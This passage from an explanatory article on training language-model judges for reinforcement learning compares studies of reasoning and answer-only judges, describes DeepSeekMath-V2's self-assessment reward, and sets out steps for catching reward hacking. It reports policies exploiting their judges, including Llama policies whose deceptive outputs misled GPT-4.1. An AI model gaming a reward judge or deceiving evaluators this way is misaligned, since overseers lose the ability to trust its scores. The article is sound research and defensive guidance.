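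The first study's judges trained with GRPO alone are the most similar to the second study's reasoning judges, and they also led to reward hacking. Both studies show that a reasoning judge can match reference verdicts well and still work poorly for training another model if its own training rewarded only the final score or verdict.

The two studies disagree about judges without reasoning, which may be because their gold evaluators differed. In both studies, the policies with the highest gold scores were usually trained with judges that had learned to imitate everything the gold evaluator wrote. The gold evaluator wrote out its reasoning in the first study but gave only a verdict in the second. A judge that resembles its gold evaluator may share its errors, and a policy that exploits those errors will get high scores from both. Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that their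 answer-only judges and gold evaluator share preferences from the Qwen models they started from.

The length of training may also matter. In the first study, scores from the gold evaluator rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, and the second study's main comparison ended before that. But the two studies' steps differ in size and method, so this is only a possibility.

Raychev and colleagues checked their result with a second evaluator, a larger Qwen model that had not been trained on the Reddit votes. It compared stories from the best checkpoints of the 4-billion-parameter policies. Stories from policies trained with answer-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, 95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%), which is inconclusive because the interval includes 50%.

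The separate results are more informative. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the answer-only side won 17 of 40 comparisons (42.5%), whereas the gold ratings imply about 69%. With 14-billion-parameter judges, it won 25 of 40 (62.5%), compared with an implied 82%. Both samples are small, but they suggest that some of the advantage depends on the gold evaluator. The second evaluator also belongs to the Qwen family and gives verdicts without reasoning, so it isn't a fully independent check.

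The studies therefore don't contradict each other, but neither shows which type of judge trains policies that people would prefer. A better test would be to train both types of judge on labels from both types of gold evaluator, then have people compare the resulting policies' outputs without knowing which judge trained which policy.

### A judge that trained a proof writer

DeepSeekMath-V2 provides the strongest evidence that a trained judge can produce a better policy, because mathematicians graded the final proofs. Shao and colleagues used their proof judge's score as the main part of the policy's reward.

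They noticed that the policy tended to call its own proofs correct even when the judge easily found errors. They therefore had it write an analysis of its own proof, and rewarded the proof and the analysis together:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m\big)$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's own score, and $m$ is the grade that the analysis receives for reporting real faults. If the format is correct and $m$ is 1, the rewards are as follows:

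| Judge's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy earns more reward for admitting a fatal error than for denying it, but a correct proof earns far more than either. The policy therefore gets the most reward by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

The judge and the policy improved in turns. In each round, the researchers trained the judge first, then started the policy from the judge's weights and trained it to write proofs. They labelled the new proofs and used them to train the next judge, which started from a model that combined the skills of writing and checking proofs. The final model did both.

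For difficult competition problems, the model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses to check each one. It then revised the highest-scoring proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Experts graded the best proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the highest human score was 90.

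AI systems have since gone well beyond competition problems, but the result still matters for judges because the policy trained on the judge's scores and its best proofs held up when people checked them. Extensive search also contributed, so the expert grades don't measure the effect of the judge's reward alone. Proofs may also be an unusually favourable case, since a specific fault in a proof is easier to confirm than a weakness in a story.

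### Judges in other released models

NVIDIA used its judge to train Nemotron 3 Nano on general requests, with the circular comparisons described above. The policy's responses soon became much longer. Most of the extra length was in its private reasoning, which the judge didn't see, so NVIDIA doesn't consider this reward hacking. NVIDIA added a bonus for responses shorter than others in the same group, and another, optional bonus for the shortest response if its quality score was also among the best. Responses became 30% shorter during training, with no loss of accuracy.

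The finished model scored 72.1% on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-V2 and 63.2% on creative writing. It had also gone through several other stages of training, so these scores don't show how much the judge contributed. GPT-4.1 assigned the scores, and it is the same judge that the Llama policies misled.

The developers of DeepSeek-V4, a more recent model from the company behind DeepSeekMath-V2, also used a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). The survey adds that companies often document such practices only partially, so it is hard to compare how well they work.

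### A procedure for training a policy

Developers can reduce the risk of reward hacking with the following steps:

1. **Choose an independent evaluator before training.** It should come from a different model family than the judge and should not have supplied the judge's labels. It also needs its own set of prompts. Several evaluators are better than one, since GPT-4.1 fell for a policy that had never trained against it.

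2. **Compare the judge's scores with the evaluator's throughout training.** If the judge's scores keep rising while the evaluator's fall, the policy is probably exploiting the judge. Raychev and colleagues saved outputs for this purpose every 10 steps. Checking only every few hundred steps would have missed the 8-billion-parameter policy's peak at step 130.

3. **Have people read samples, even if every score is rising.** The readers should see a random sample, some of the highest-scoring outputs, and outputs from before and after any sudden jump in score. If 5% of outputs exploit the judge, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Readers should also look for repetition, such as stories that all begin the same way.

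4. **Stop early.** The best checkpoint is the one with the highest score from the independent evaluator, provided that the human readers find no exploitation. As with the judge's own checkpoints, the winning score is probably a little too high, so developers should measure the final result on new prompts.

5. **Retrain the judge on the policy's new outputs.** These should include outputs that exploited the old judge, together with ordinary good and bad responses. People, or a check that the policy has not deceived, need to supply the labels. If gpt-oss-120b had labelled the deceptive Llama outputs, the new judge would have learned to reward them. Training can then resume from a checkpoint saved before the exploitation began.
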